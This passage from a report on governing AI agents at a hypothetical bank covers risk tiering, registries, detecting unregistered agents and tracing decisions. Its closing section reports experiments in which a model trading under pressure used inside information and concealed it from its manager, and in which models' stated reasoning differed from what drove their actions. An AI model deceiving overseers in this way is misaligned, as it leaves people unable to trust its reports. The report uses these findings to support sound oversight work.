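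### Tiering by consequence and authority

The risk tier should depend on how much harm an agent could do and how much authority the bank has given it. The OCC suggests that classification may rest on potential consequences, transfer of agency (how far the agent decides and acts in place of a person) and the degree of human oversight, rather than on technical sophistication. Most ASIFMA members took a similar view when MAS proposed complexity as one of three dimensions for rating AI, objecting that complexity doesn't reliably indicate harm. They added that a rule classing every agent as complex would make the measure less useful.

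One agent at Aldermere uses a small, cheap language model to read customers' requests for fee refunds and pays those that fit a written policy. It can pay up to $500 per request without approval and handles 400 requests a day. If a fault made it pay every request in full, the bank could lose up to $200,000 in one working day. Another agent, a drafting assistant, uses the most capable model the bank can buy. It reads hundreds of pages and writes first drafts of internal policy papers, but it can't send them to anyone, and an employee edits every draft. Its mistakes may be subtle, but they do no harm until a person adopts them.

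A simple grid is enough to separate the two.

| Worst plausible consequence | A person acts on the draft | The agent acts after approval | The agent acts alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minor and reversible | Low | Low | Medium |
| Harm to some customers, or a loss the bank can absorb | Low | Medium | High |
| Severe or irreversible | Medium | High | High |

The payment agent is in the high tier and the drafting assistant is in the low tier. If Aldermere let the assistant email its drafts directly to customers, the assistant would move to the high tier, even with the same model. Adding an approver would move the payment agent down to medium, but only if the approver can check the payments. Someone who approves 400 payments in an eight-hour day has 72 seconds for each, with no breaks. Morrison Foerster describes "human-in-the-loop" control as review and approval before an action. An employee who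 clicks "approve" 400 times without reading is not reviewing the payments, so the bank should tier the agent as one that acts alone.

Many firms would prefer a longer scorecard. The OCC's framework, in Morrison Foerster's summary, gives nine factors that could be relevant. Four concern the agent's actions: how serious its decisions are, whether the bank can undo them, how they affect customers and finances, and how independently it acts. The other five are how sensitive its data are, how explainable its output is, where the agent came from, how wide its permissions are, and how it and other systems depend on each other. These factors are sensible to consider, but averaging them can make agents with very different risks look almost equally risky. Suppose a reviewer scores the payment agent and the drafting assistant from 1 to 5 on each factor. The payment agent gets 17 points on the first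 four factors and 6 on the other five, so it averages 2.6. The drafting assistant gets only 4 points on the first four but 17 on the rest, because its model is opaque and it reads confidential papers, so it averages 2.3. A bank that uses a scorecard should let a high score for consequence and autonomy set a minimum tier that the other factors can't lower.

Complexity still matters because it affects how a bank should test an agent. ASIFMA would keep it as a secondary factor, which seems about right. Aldermere should also repeat the tiering whenever an agent gains a tool, a new group of users or a larger limit, because any of these can move the agent to another row or column.

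### From draft to retirement

The status field should show more than whether an agent is on or off. *Registry-Governed Agent Lifecycle* (Kang and Wang, 2026) proposes five states and requires test evidence for each promotion.

| State | What the agent may do | What moves it there |
|---|---|---|
| Draft | Run in development only | Registration |
| Approved | Run in a limited trial | Passing minimum scores on an initial test |
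| Published | Serve live users | Repeated passes and a person's sign-off |
| Deprecated | Keep running, with a warning to its users | Falling scores, a better version or an overdue test |
| Retired | Nothing; its history stays on file for audit | End of a grace period, with no remaining users or traffic |

A deprecated agent can return to published if it passes again. After a critical failure, such as a data breach, a published agent goes straight back to draft. A bank would do better to add a "suspended" state, so that staff can tell from the inventory whether an agent has leaked customer data or is just newly started.

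Kang and Wang tried the scheme on six human resources agents, built from three models, each hosted in two ways. The agents built on Nova Pro scored 0.73 for helpfulness on single questions, above the minimum of 0.70. In longer conversations their score fell to 0.22, and they stayed at "approved" in the registry. Aldermere's refund agent similarly needs to be tested on whole disputes.

The trial also shows how a gate can fail. The minimum score for correctness was 0.90, but the first round of results lists an agent with a score of 0.80 as passing. That round used only five prompts per agent, far too few to tell a 90% success rate from an 80% one. The ceiling for harmful output was 5%, which would allow up to 1,000 harmful runs a day at Aldermere's volume of 20,000. Kang and Wang present the trial as a check on the architecture, not as a statistical benchmark. A bank could borrow the states,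 but it should set its own thresholds for each tier.

Published agents also need a deadline for retesting. Kang and Wang set it at seven days, after which the registry flags the agent as stale and starts a new test. An agent that fails becomes deprecated. Weekly testing is reasonable where software can run the tests, while reviews that need people might be quarterly for high-tier agents and yearly for low-tier ones.

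Retiring an agent can break other systems that depend on it. *AgentHub* (Pautsch, Läufer and colleagues, 2025) cites the left-pad incident, in which the removal of one trivial package from a public software registry disrupted thousands of projects that depended on it. Before Aldermere retires its investigation agent, it should check both the downstream field and recent traces for agents that still rely on it. It should then move them to a replacement, cancel the old agent's credential and keep the inventory entry. If the credential isn't cancelled, the old agent will still have access even though the inventory lists it as retired.

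Pautsch and colleagues also record changes of state in an append-only log, so people can't edit or delete old events. With a reason and time recorded for each event, the bank can show an examiner in December who approved an agent in March and which limits applied then. An ordinary spreadsheet shows only the latest version unless someone kept old copies.

### Making registration hard to avoid

A team that forgets to register an agent usually loses nothing by it. Aldermere can change that by making an entry a condition of running the agent:

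1. The team creates a draft entry and receives an identifier.
2. After approval, the access-management system issues a credential that carries the identifier and grants only the permissions in the entry.
3. The software release system refuses to put an agent into live use without an approved entry.
4. The gateway through which agents reach language models rejects calls without a valid identifier.
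5. The credential expires if the owner misses a review or retires the agent.

Kang and Wang use a milder form of this. When an agent searches their registry for help with a task, it sees only published agents, so an agent that fails its tests becomes harder to find. But an agent that already has the failed agent's address might still be able to call it. If the failed agent can move money, the bank should also cancel its credential.

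The five steps work best on platforms that the bank administers itself. At Aldermere those platforms host the 140 agents that technology teams built and the 150 low-code agents, or 72.5% of the total. For the 60 agents inside bought software, the bank can turn off a feature or its connection to customer data only if the vendor provides a way to do so. Any of the 50 coding agents that still use a developer's credential will need their own credentials before the bank can enforce anything on them. Even then some agents will go unregistered, and the bank will have to search for them.

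A slow approval process can make the inventory inaccurate. If approval takes six weeks, a team with a deadline may run its new agent on an approved agent's credential, and the inventory will show one agent where two are running. Registering a low-tier agent should therefore take minutes. The bank can automatically approve low-tier agents that use only a fixed set of harmless permissions, and keep the approval queue for those that need more.

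Owners also leave. If every agent had a different owner and 12% of them left each year, Aldermere would have 48 ownerless agents a year, or almost one a week, not counting those whose owners change jobs within the bank. An agent that runs on its creator's account may stop mid-task when the bank closes that account, while one with its own account will keep running, perhaps for years, without anyone noticing that it is no longer needed. Pautsch and colleagues describe the same problem in software registries, where abandoned packages can remain available and look healthy.

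The bank can fix this by connecting the inventory to staff records. When the owner of RB-0147 resigns, the deputy takes over that day, and the business line has perhaps ten working days to name a successor. The successor then confirms the agent's purpose, permissions and shutdown contact. If nobody accepts the job, the bank suspends the agent. The credit card agent handles 250 disputes a day, so the business line also needs enough staff to handle them during a suspension. Otherwise the central team will face strong pressure to extend the deadline.

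### Forms and technical registries

A form-based register suits facts that only people know, such as why an agent exists and what would happen to customers if it failed. It is a poor source for facts that change without anyone updating the form. Technical registries collect some of these changing facts from the agents or the platforms. *Evolution of AI Agent Registry Solutions* (Singh, Ehtesham and colleagues, 2025) compares five such registries, and Kang and Wang describe a sixth, from Amazon's cloud business.

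| Registry | What it holds | What it checks or controls |
|---|---|---|
| A2A agent cards | A file in which an agent's publisher lists its skills, address and login method | The server's identity, through ordinary web certificates |
| MCP Registry | Descriptions of servers that offer tools to agents | The publisher's account and, for some names, control of a web domain |
| AGNTCY Agent Directory Service | Skills, dependencies and constraints | Who signed a record, and whether anyone has altered it |
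| NANDA Index | Statements about an agent's identity and abilities | Cryptographic credentials behind those statements |
| Microsoft Entra Agent ID | Agents' identities in a company's own directory | Access conditions, policies and lifecycle |
| AWS AgentCore registry | Model, tools, version, status and test scores | Approval steps and an audit log |

The first four mainly help agents and developers find one another, often across companies. They can establish who published a record or whether it is genuine, but not whether an agent is suitable for refunding customers. A valid A2A card could describe an agent that nobody at the bank has approved. The last two are closer to what a central risk function needs, because they control access or status inside the firm. But Kang and Wang point out that cloud registries generally leave the link between test results and status to other software, so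 a manager can promote an agent that has never passed a test.

The term "agent card" has two meanings. In A2A, a standard for communication between agents, the card is a machine-readable file that other software uses to connect to the agent. Elsayed and Jones use the term for a summary, written for people, that lists an agent's owner, risk assessment, expected behaviour, autonomy and connections. A vendor that promises "agent cards" may be offering only the connection file.

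A bank needs both the form and the technical feeds, joined by the identifier. Elsayed and Jones suggest generating cards automatically from the platforms on which agents run. Aldermere could do this for permissions, model versions and the date of the last run, and leave purpose, forbidden uses and customer impact to the owner. Where a fact appears in both the form and the feeds, software can compare the two every night. If the entry for RB-0147 gives a refund limit of $200 and the access system allows $2,000, somebody should investigate that morning. Setting up the feeds takes more work when a bank uses several suppliers. GFMA reports that major AI providers often have their own formats for audit logs and controls, which firms have to connect one by one.

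### Objections to the burden

Industry groups mostly accept inventories but object to how much regulators want in them. ASIFMA told MAS that recording full details for every use, model, system and third-party feature could create an "immense operational burden" and discourage firms from adopting AI. It proposed the full set of fields for higher-risk uses and a minimal set for the rest. GFMA made a similar case to the FSB, which took comments on its sound practices until 22 July 2026. It asked the FSB to present keeping inventories in dedicated tools as an example rather than an expected approach, and to allow lighter documentation of low-risk internal uses.

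Tiering inventory entries by risk removes most of the burden of documenting agents. Suppose a full entry takes two hours, a minimal one takes ten minutes, and 60 of Aldermere's 400 agents are in the high tier. Full entries for all 400 would take 800 hours, while full entries for the high tier and minimal ones for the rest would take about 177. Every agent still needs at least a minimal entry, because the bank has to know an agent exists before it can decide that the agent is low-risk. An identifier, owner, purpose, permissions, tier and status would be enough.

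GFMA also suggests that business lines could test and monitor lower-risk agents without the second line. This would save the central team a lot of time, but it would also give business lines a reason to choose the low tier. The central team should at least write the tiering rules and check a sample. If it reassesses 30 low-tier entries each quarter and finds that six belong in a higher tier, it has good reason to check the rest.

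MAS met some of these objections. Xinhua's *Singapore issues AI risk-management guidelines for financial institutions* (2026) reports that firms can apply the final guidelines in proportion to risk and in phases. ASIFMA had asked for templates and checklists, and seven weeks later MAS announced a toolkit from an industry consortium. Rahmat Lim's *MAS launches AI risk management toolkit for financial services sector* (2026) describes a handbook on finding, rating and listing AI uses, along with case studies from firms, so smaller institutions no longer have to invent their own method.

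MAS appears to have been less accommodating on suppliers. ASIFMA wanted the guidelines to cover only AI that a firm procures, not AI that suppliers use in their own operations or to deliver a service. CNA's *Financial institutions remain accountable for third-party AI under new MAS guidelines* (2026) reports that firms will be accountable for AI in the services they deliver, including AI that third parties develop or operate. A firm in Singapore would therefore be unwise to leave suppliers' agents out of its inventory, even if it knows little about them.

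Stale entries are a more serious objection, because they can mislead the people who rely on the list. If 5% of entries become wrong each month and nobody corrects them, 46% will be wrong after a year (1 − 0.95¹²), or about 184 of Aldermere's 400. Correcting the list every quarter would keep the share at or below 14%, or about 57 entries. Participants in the Risk.net roundtable, which Cisco helped convene, wanted to replace periodic registers with live visibility. Cisco sells monitoring products, but the arithmetic still supports live updates for any field that software can refresh.

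The overhead of central upkeep also grows with the number of agents. In *Agentic AI Governance and Lifecycle Management in Healthcare*, Prakash, Lind and Sisodia (2026) simulated health care organisations of three sizes and compared a full governance system with a registry alone, a lighter framework and no governance. The full system, which tied retirement to cancelling credentials, had 56–63% fewer incidents than no governance. However, the overhead of centralisation grew faster than the number of agents, and about 80% of the benefit disappeared if adoption stalled. Prakash and colleagues assumed the event and detection rates, so the results are weak evidence of what a real hospital or bank would gain, but they give some reason to start with an inventory that the firm can maintain.

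Automatic updates can't keep the purpose field current. The roundtable's participants noted that a tool may start as research support, become part of a regular workflow and eventually shape operational decisions. Its model, permissions and owner might all stay the same, so a nightly comparison wouldn't detect the change. The bank has to ask the owner what people now use the agent for and compare the answer with the usage figures.

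## Finding unregistered agents and estimating how many are missing

A bank can correct a stale inventory entry by asking the agent's owner, but an unregistered agent has no recorded owner. The central risk function has to find these agents through records kept for other purposes, such as access logs and bills, and then estimate how many it still hasn't found.

### Why self-registration leaves gaps

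Some of the best evidence comes from US federal agencies, which have had to list their uses of AI since an executive order of December 2020. The Government Accountability Office (GAO) has audited several of these lists. The lists count use cases, few of which are likely to be agents. But the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the US tax agency, compiles its list much as a bank would, by telling each business unit to submit its own entries.

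GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) examined that list, which grew from 10 use cases in August 2022 to 126 in June 2025. Units were supposed to enter a use as soon as it began, but many did so late. The IRS began work on a tool for spotting possible insider threats in November 2022 but didn't list it until June 2025. Another 43 uses began before August 2022 but weren't added to the internal inventory until 2023 or later.

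GAO also looked for missing entries by reading documents and interviewing the officials responsible. The IRS had left out the AI that a contractor, ID.me, used to verify taxpayers' identities, and several contracted tools that gather online information for criminal cases. Officials said they hadn't known ID.me was using AI. Others knew about the governance process but not that it applied to contracted tools. Criminal investigators said they might have withheld entries to avoid revealing information outside law enforcement.

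A bank's fraud team could have the same worry about its agents. GAO's suggestion for the investigators would also work for the team, which could put a brief entry in the main inventory and keep the details in a separate restricted list. Clearer rules would help people who misunderstand what to register, but they wouldn't get people to report agents they don't know they have.

### Errors across the federal government

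GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2023) covers more agencies in less depth. GAO compared the fiscal year 2022 inventories of 23 large civilian agencies with the official instructions. Twenty agencies reported 1,241 use cases between them, and three said they had none. Only five of the 20 gave complete information on every use case.

| Error | Agencies | Extent |
|---|---|---|
| Required information missing | 13 | 346 uses had no stage of development |
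| Stage not among the permitted answers | 9 | 151 uses |
| Research projects that the instructions excluded | 9 | 277 uses |
| Entries that were not AI | 2 | One department later removed 15 |
| Duplicate entries | 4 | Eight uses had matching names and summaries |

Agencies blamed staff mistakes and different readings of the instructions. The Department of Veterans Affairs entered "FDA approved" as a stage of development because, it said, none of the permitted answers fit and the form had no "other" option. A bank could avoid some of these problems by first testing its form on a few business lines.

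GAO's 2023 method could find errors in the uses an agency listed, but not uses it had never listed. The Small Business Administration (SBA) was one of the three agencies that reported no AI uses. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (May 2026), on small business contracting, found that the SBA had not consistently reported the required annual inventory. According to the trade publication MeriTalk, the SBA released its first public inventory in March 2026, listing seven uses, all in early development. Its earlier report of no uses may therefore have been correct, but there was no inventory from which to confirm it.

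GAO recommended that 15 agencies correct their AI inventories, and its 2024 status notes still listed all 15 recommendations as open. The Department of Homeland Security had sent a newer inventory, but that also had gaps. In February 2026 GAO found the required information in the department's latest inventory, according to EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Required Information in DHS AI Inventory; Oversight Questions Remain*. An earlier audit by the department's inspector general had found 66 uses that the department listed internally but left out of public reporting without formal justification. An inventory can have every field filled in and still omit some uses, so a bank should report how complete its entries are separately from how many agents are missing.

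### What surveys of companies add

GAO's reviews don't give a coverage rate or include banks. Most figures for companies come from surveys, often by firms that sell a remedy. IBM, for example, reports that 18% of organisations keep a current and complete inventory of their agents, but gives no sample size or question wording alongside the figure. The figure could be too low because IBM benefits from a low number, or too high because managers who have never searched for unregistered agents may sincerely report that their inventory is complete.

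*Governing at Machine Speed* (Bokkasam and Durgalakshmi, 2026) cites a survey by the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, and Token Security, a vendor. The paper first reports that organisations had 82% confidence in their governance of agents but actively monitored only 47.1% of them. It later gives 47.1% as the share of agents without active monitoring, so the figure needs checking against the original survey before it is quoted. Neither version measures how many agents are unregistered, because a firm can register an agent without monitoring it.

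Two figures from finance concern governance frameworks and policies rather than agent inventories. *AI Governance for Institutional Readiness in Finance* (Aldridge and Krawciw, 2026) reports that 88% of finance professionals who answered a LinkedIn poll had no operational governance framework for agents. The respondents chose to take part, so they may not resemble the industry. The paper also offers firmer evidence from regulatory filings, in which 24 of 75 large US money managers that disclosed using AI reported a formal governance policy.

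Sharma (2026), in *The AI risk that few organizations are governing*, writes that few enterprises can say how many AI agents have access to their financial systems. Sharma is a senior partner at EY, which sells consulting on the subject, and offers no data for the claim. Most firms' inventories are plausibly incomplete, but these sources can't show by how much, so a bank has to measure its own coverage.

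### Where to look

Seven kinds of record can reveal agents that nobody registered. Each has blind spots, so a bank needs several.

| Source | Agents it tends to reveal | Agents it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Identity and credential logs | Agents with their own account, key or delegated access | Agents that work under an employee's login |
| Calls to model providers | Custom-built agents and coding agents on the bank's network | Agents on a supplier's servers, or on a model the bank hosts itself |
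| Cloud and low-code platform exports | Agents built on that platform, often with their creator and last run | Agents built elsewhere, including on trial accounts |
| Invoices and expense claims | Paid tools that a team bought without the IT department | Free tools and agents included in an existing licence |
| Software supplier notices | Agents that arrive in updates | Features that the supplier doesn't announce |
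| Device scans | Browser extensions and coding agents on staff computers | Agents in the cloud or on personal devices |
| Staff attestations | Agents that leave no technical record within the bank's reach | Agents that people forget, hide or don't recognise |

Identity logs are a good place to start because an agent needs some form of access to do anything useful. They include delegated access, which an employee grants by clicking "allow" when, for example, a scheduling tool requests access to a mailbox. Agents are harder to spot when they use a person's login. *The Integrator Advantage* (Koch and Wellbrock, 2026) cites another Cloud Security Alliance finding, that 68% of surveyed organisations can't clearly tell human activity from an agent's. Unusual behaviour can help, such as an employee account opening 900 files between 2 and 3 a.m. Shared accounts also hide agents, so the twelve card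 dispute agents described earlier would appear in the logs as only six credentials.

Calls to model providers, by contrast, turn up too many possible agents. An employee asking a chatbot for a synonym may contact the same web address as an agent that approves refunds. Bokkasam and Durgalakshmi propose, but haven't tested, software that would tell AI systems apart from other traffic by their patterns of interaction, use of text and response times. For now, staff will probably have to investigate the heaviest and most regular callers themselves.

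Unregistered agents are hard to find by searching contracts. IRS procurement officials told GAO that a contract may never mention AI, because it describes the result the agency wants rather than the technology. The IRS still had thousands of contracting documents to examine. But an official who had tried keyword searches thought they were feasible, and GAO advised choosing the keywords with the AI governance team. Aldermere could search for phrases such as "automated resolution" as well as "AI", then ask the suppliers it finds whether their products contain agents. If a supplier says yes, an administrator still has to check whether anyone at the bank has switched the agent on.

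The wording of staff attestations greatly affects which agents staff report. Someone who answers "no" to "Do you use any AI agents?" may answer "yes" to "Does any software send messages, change records or start tasks for you without asking each time?" Answers to the second question will also include some ordinary scripts, but staff can remove those later.

The sources also differ in speed. Identity logs can show a new agent the same day, while an invoice may take a month and an annual attestation up to a year. IBM recommends continuous discovery over a one-time audit. This makes sense for logs that software can read.

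### Turning finds into decisions

Suppose Aldermere combines 30 days of identity logs, calls to model providers and platform exports into one scan, which returns 1,100 records. Staff merge 610 that repeat an agent already found in another log and set aside 240 that are scripts or chatbots, which leaves 250 agents.

Staff next match the agents they found to the inventory. An identifier on the credential is the best evidence of a match, followed by the platform's own reference number. Where neither exists, staff can compare the creator, tools and systems reached. A matching name isn't enough, because four teams may each have built something called "Refund helper". Aldermere finds that 200 of the 250 agents are registered and 50 are not.

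Each of the 50 agents needs an owner before anyone can decide what to do with it. The most likely owner is whoever created the account, followed by the manager whose budget pays for the agent, and then its main user. If nobody accepts, the head of the business line should become the owner by default, because otherwise the agents nobody wants to answer for will stay unresolved the longest.

The central team and the new owner then choose one of three outcomes:

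- **Register** the agent if its purpose and permissions are acceptable.
- **Restrict** it, and register it with the tighter limits, if the purpose is sound but the access is too wide. An agent that emails customers might be limited to writing drafts.
- **Retire** it if nobody needs it, and cancel its credential.

Suppose Aldermere registers 30 of the 50 as they are, restricts 12 and retires eight. The team should deal first with agents that can move money, and should normally remove that permission on the day it finds them. Before stopping an agent completely, the team should check for unfinished work, since customers may be waiting for refunds that only that agent is processing.

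The bank should not punish employees who come forward, or others will hide their agents better. It should also make declaring an agent quick. IRS governance officials told GAO they would rather have a partial entry than none, and accepted some that gave only a name, contacts and a business unit. Accepting partial entries can lower the inventory's quality. GAO found at least one quality problem in 62 entries, and the IRS had suspended its quality reviews after losing staff. Aldermere could accept a partial entry on the first day and suspend the agent if the owner hasn't completed the entry within, say, 20 working days.

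### Estimating what no source has found

Capture-recapture, a method ecologists use to estimate the number of fish in a lake, also works with two lists of agents. Ecologists catch some fish, mark them, put them back and later catch a second batch. If 80% of the second batch carry a mark, then about 80% of the fish in the lake probably do too. Aldermere's inventory serves as the first catch and its scan as the second.

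The estimated total is the size of the first list times the size of the second, divided by the number of agents on both:

400 × 250 / 200 = 500

| | Found by the scan | Not found by the scan | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registered | 200 | 200 | 400 |
| Unregistered | 50 | about 50 (inferred) | about 100 |
| Total | 250 | about 250 | about 500 |

The scan found half of the registered agents. If it is equally good at finding unregistered ones, the 50 it found are about half of those too, so about 50 more remain unidentified. The register then covers about 80% of all agents (400 / 500). Only the 50 unregistered agents found by the scan are confirmed; the rest are inferred. Chance alone would give the estimated total a 95% range of roughly 480 to 520.

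The bank must make this calculation with the inventory as it stood before the scan. If staff first register the agents they found, all 250 will match and coverage will appear to be 100%. Once Aldermere has registered 42 of the 50 unregistered agents it found and retired the other eight, a fair estimate is that 442 of 492 running agents are registered, or about 90%, because the 50 inferred agents are still missing from the inventory.

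The estimate rests on several assumptions:

- **The set of agents stays the same.** An agent launched after the inventory snapshot but before the scan will look like a registration failure. The bank should take both lists over the same period.
- **The matches are right.** If 20 of the 50 apparently unregistered agents were in the inventory under other names, the overlap would be 220, the total about 455 and coverage 88%. Missed matches make the estimate too high, and false matches make it too low.
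- **Both lists count the same thing.** A scan that counts credentials can't be compared with an inventory of agent definitions. Entries for agents that no longer run also inflate the total. If 40 of the 400 were dead, the estimate would fall from 500 to 450, though coverage would stay at 80%.
- **The lists are independent.** Registering an agent should make it neither easier nor harder for the scan to find.

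Aldermere could accidentally break the last assumption by scanning only the log of calls the gateway accepted. That scan would find only agents with identifiers, so coverage would look perfect. The bank needs to look for traffic that bypasses the gateway.

### When both lists catch the easy agents

Independence usually fails because agents on platforms the bank administers are easy to register and scan, while agents inside a supplier's product are hard to register or scan. The two lists then overlap more than they would by chance. The formula divides by the overlap, so the estimate comes out too low.

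Suppose Aldermere separates the agents on its own platforms from those elsewhere, and the same counts divide like this:

| Where the agent runs | Registered | Found by the scan | On both lists | Estimated total | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Platforms the bank administers | 290 | 198 | 174 | 330 | 88% |
| Elsewhere | 110 | 52 | 26 | 220 | 50% |
| Sum of the two | 400 | 250 | 200 | 550 | 73% |

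The single calculation gave 500 agents, and the separate ones add up to 550. This raises the estimated number of agents missing from both lists from 50 to 100, and 84 of those are outside the bank's own platforms. Aldermere should search there next, perhaps by questioning suppliers and scanning developers' computers.

Separate estimates are less precise because each uses fewer matches. With only 26 matches, the range from chance alone is about 170 to 270 agents elsewhere. Splitting the lists into ten small groups would produce estimates that are mostly noise.

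A third list, for example from device scans, helps to check the estimate from the first two. If every pair of lists gives a total near 500, the estimate is more believable. If one pair gives 500 and another 700, at least one of the assumptions has failed. The bank can also plant harmless test agents to see which ones its searches find, as a later section explains. But the calculation can't count agents that have no chance of appearing on any list, such as one that an employee runs at home on a personal account. Aldermere should therefore tell its risk committee that it has "probably at least 500" agents, and show how it calculated that figure.

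### Coverage by risk tier

An overall coverage figure of 80% gives an agent that formats meeting notes the same weight as one that sends payments. Of the 400 registered agents, 60 are in the high tier. Staff assign a tier to every agent the scan found and count 50 in the high tier, of which 30 are registered. The estimated number of high-tier agents is therefore 60 × 50 / 30 = 100, so coverage in that tier is only 60%. In the other tiers, the scan found 200 agents, of which 170 are registered. The estimate there is 340 × 200 / 170 = 400 agents, with coverage of 85%, and the estimated total is still 500.

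A firm can combine the tiers into one coverage figure by giving high-tier agents more weight. If each counts ten times as much as any other agent, Aldermere's weighted coverage is 67% (940 / 1,400). The weighting matters when a team has a target to meet, because registering 40 missing agents would raise plain coverage from 80% to 88% whatever their tier. Weighted coverage would rise to 70% if those agents were low-tier, and to 96% if they were the 40 missing high-tier agents.

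The factor of ten is arbitrary, though, and a committee could argue about it at length. It is simpler to report coverage for each tier alongside the total and set the strictest target for the high tier. The high-tier estimate is rough because it is based on only 30 matches. But the scan definitely found 20 unregistered high-tier agents, and the committee should ask what has happened to each of them.

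## Recording what each agent does

An inventory entry describes what an agent is for and what it may do. To find out what the agent did on a given day, a reviewer needs its traces. By default, most tracing software leaves out much of what a bank would want recorded, so the bank has to decide which details to store, where and for how long.

### One refund, span by span

A customer disputes a $340 credit card charge. Aldermere's investigation agent, RB-0143, concludes that the charge is fraudulent and passes the case to the refund agent, RB-0147. The refund agent can refund at most $200 on its own, so an employee has to approve this refund. The run might leave the following trace.

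| Span | Time | What happens | What the span should hold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Request | 10:02:00 | RB-0143 hands over the case | Case number, the finding, both agents' identifiers |
| Retrieved data | 10:02:01 | The agent reads the refund policy and the card transactions | Each document's name, version and date |
| Model call | 10:02:03 | The model proposes a full refund | Model release, version of the instructions, input and output |
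| Tool call | 10:02:06 | The agent asks the payment system for $340, and the system holds the request | Tool, amount, card, response |
| Human approval | 10:41:30 | An employee approves the refund | Who approved it, what they saw, when they opened the case |
| Outcome | 10:41:32 | The payment system pays | The payment system's own reference number |

All six spans share one trace identifier. Each also carries the identifier of the span that started it, so software can rebuild the sequence even when steps overlap. A real trace would be longer, because an agent usually calls its model again after each tool result.

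Small omissions can change what a reviewer concludes. If the record leaves out when the employee opened the case, the 39 minutes between the request and the approval look like careful consideration. An opening time of 10:41:18 would show that the review took twelve seconds.

Recording document versions matters just as much. *TRACE* (2026), a paper on tracing agents' errors to the material they work from, describes a fault that researchers planted in a payment agent. An outdated instruction file sends invoices under $50,000 to the ordinary accounts team, while the current policy sets the limit at $25,000. The fault is meant to make the agent misroute a $45,000 invoice and ignore two later warnings that the procurement team has to review it. A trace that recorded the file's name but not its version would show the agent following its instructions, without showing that they were out of date.

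### The OpenTelemetry conventions

OpenTelemetry is an open-source project that sets common formats for telemetry, so that one supplier's tools can read another's data. Its conventions for generative AI give standard names to operations and fields. *Inside the LLM Call* shows a typical trace, in which one span for the whole agent run contains a span for each model call and tool call. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* adds fields for the agent's identifier, name and version, and for the conversation it belongs to.

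The agent conventions also have separate fields for the model requested and the model that responded. An agent might request "gpt-4" and get an answer from "gpt-4-0613". Aldermere could detect some unannounced vendor updates by comparing the two fields every day. The provider field is less reliable, because a hosting platform can pass a request on to another company's model.

The conventions are still changing. Wang (2026), in *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions*, reports that they moved to a separate repository in June 2026, still had the status "Development", and had no official release as of 21 August. (Wang writes for TrueFoundry, which sells a gateway for AI traffic.) The old page now carries only a notice, OpenTelemetry's *Moved*. Software written for version 1.36 or earlier should keep producing the old fields unless its user chooses otherwise. Two of Aldermere's agents could therefore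 follow the conventions but use different names for the same thing. A dashboard that looks for the new name would show zero for one of them, with no error message. The bank should pick one version and convert all other data to it on arrival.

A bigger problem for a bank is that the conventions leave content out by default. OpenTelemetry's *Inside the LLM Call* explains that telemetry normally includes only details such as model names, token counts (a measure of how much text the model handled) and durations. With those settings, the refund trace would show that the agent called the refund tool, but not the $340 it requested or the card it named. According to a guide from the database vendor Greptime (2026), one line of Python can add tracing to an application built on OpenAI's software, but recording prompts and answers requires a separate setting. A team could therefore truthfully tell the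 central risk function that it had installed OpenTelemetry and still have no record of any refund amounts.

OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* gives teams three options for content: record none, put it on the spans, or store it elsewhere and put a reference on the spans. OpenTelemetry recommends outside storage for live systems with sensitive data or large volumes, because it allows separate access controls. That suits a bank, although the document still lists a common format for the references as work to be done.

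Even with all content switched on, the conventions lack fields that a regulated firm needs. TinyFish's *the otel genai spec has an implicit reader* points out that the conventions identify the software that ran but not who authorised it to act. They have no field for whether policy permitted a tool call, and none that links a person's approval to the action approved. Ren and colleagues identify two more missing fields, both specific to finance: the date as of which an input was true, and the intent behind an order. Under the conventions, the record of a retrieved document should include at least an identifier and a relevance score, so a bank that wants to detect outdated policies has to add the version number itself.

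### What a reviewer needs to reconstruct a decision

The November 2026 survey of trading agents by Ren and colleagues lists ten signals that a reviewer may need. The table below applies them to the refund, ordered from most to least common in the survey.

| Signal | In the refund case | Where Aldermere would record it |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning and confidence | The agent's stated grounds for refunding | Model output, if the team switches content on |
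| Time-stamped inputs | The complaint, policy and transactions | Retrieval and tool spans, with added dates and versions |
| Model version and configuration | The model release and version 14 of the instructions | Existing fields, plus the instructions |
| Messages between agents | The finding from RB-0143 | Model input, if the team switches content on |
| Evaluation over time | How often past refunds proved wrong | Scores attached to traces later |
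| State and memory | Any stored belief about the customer | Memory operations, plus a link to the belief's source |
| Order linked to intent | The refund, tied to the finding and the limit that applied | The bank's own field |
| Human intervention | The employee's approval | The bank's own field |
| External records | The card network's record of the refund | A reference to the outside record |
| Identical-input replay | The same case, run again | A separate test that uses the stored inputs |

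Ren and colleagues then checked which signals each study in their survey recorded. They counted a signal only if the study used it as evidence about the agent's behaviour. For example, naming the model didn't count as recording its version, but comparing behaviour before and after a model's training cutoff did.

They treat five of the ten signals as the minimum for reconstructing a decision: time-stamped inputs, reasoning, model version and configuration, the link from each order to the intent behind it, and human intervention. No study records more than three of these. Alpha Arena, a contest in which models traded real money, and NextFund, a platform that tracks agents' portfolios, both record the inputs, reasoning and order links, but not approvals. Many studies record none of the ten signals, mostly because they score answers or outcomes and don't keep individual decisions.

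One person coded all the studies, often from summaries, and Ren and colleagues call the coding provisional. The main finding would be wrong only if the coder made at least two mistakes about the same study, which seems unlikely for papers read in full. But a summary can easily omit details, so some studies may record more than the survey reports. The survey also covers published research, and a bank's production systems may well keep better records than an academic prototype.

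The choice of five is debatable too. The survey's broader test also covers retrieved context and tool calls but does not mention reasoning. A bank should keep all of them. For the refund, the policy the agent retrieved is more useful than the paragraph it wrote afterwards.

### Why the agent's explanation is a claim to test

Reasoning is the most commonly recorded signal, but it is the weakest in the ranking of evidence described earlier. An agent's explanation does badly on all three properties that Ren and colleagues use to rank evidence: whether someone declared, observed or inferred a fact; whether anything beyond observation supports it, such as a check against a rule or an experiment; and who could have changed the record.

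The survey cites several experiments in which models' explanations were misleading. Scheurer, Balesni and Hobbhahn had GPT-4 play a trader, put it under pressure and gave it inside information. In most runs the model used that information to trade, and it usually concealed this from its manager. GPT-4 is an old model now, but in one test in Alpha Arena, which ran in late 2025, a model's visible reasoning differed from its internal reasoning. AlMarri and colleagues found that in financial classification tasks, models' accounts of which inputs mattered did not match the inputs that drove their answers, which can happen without any deception.

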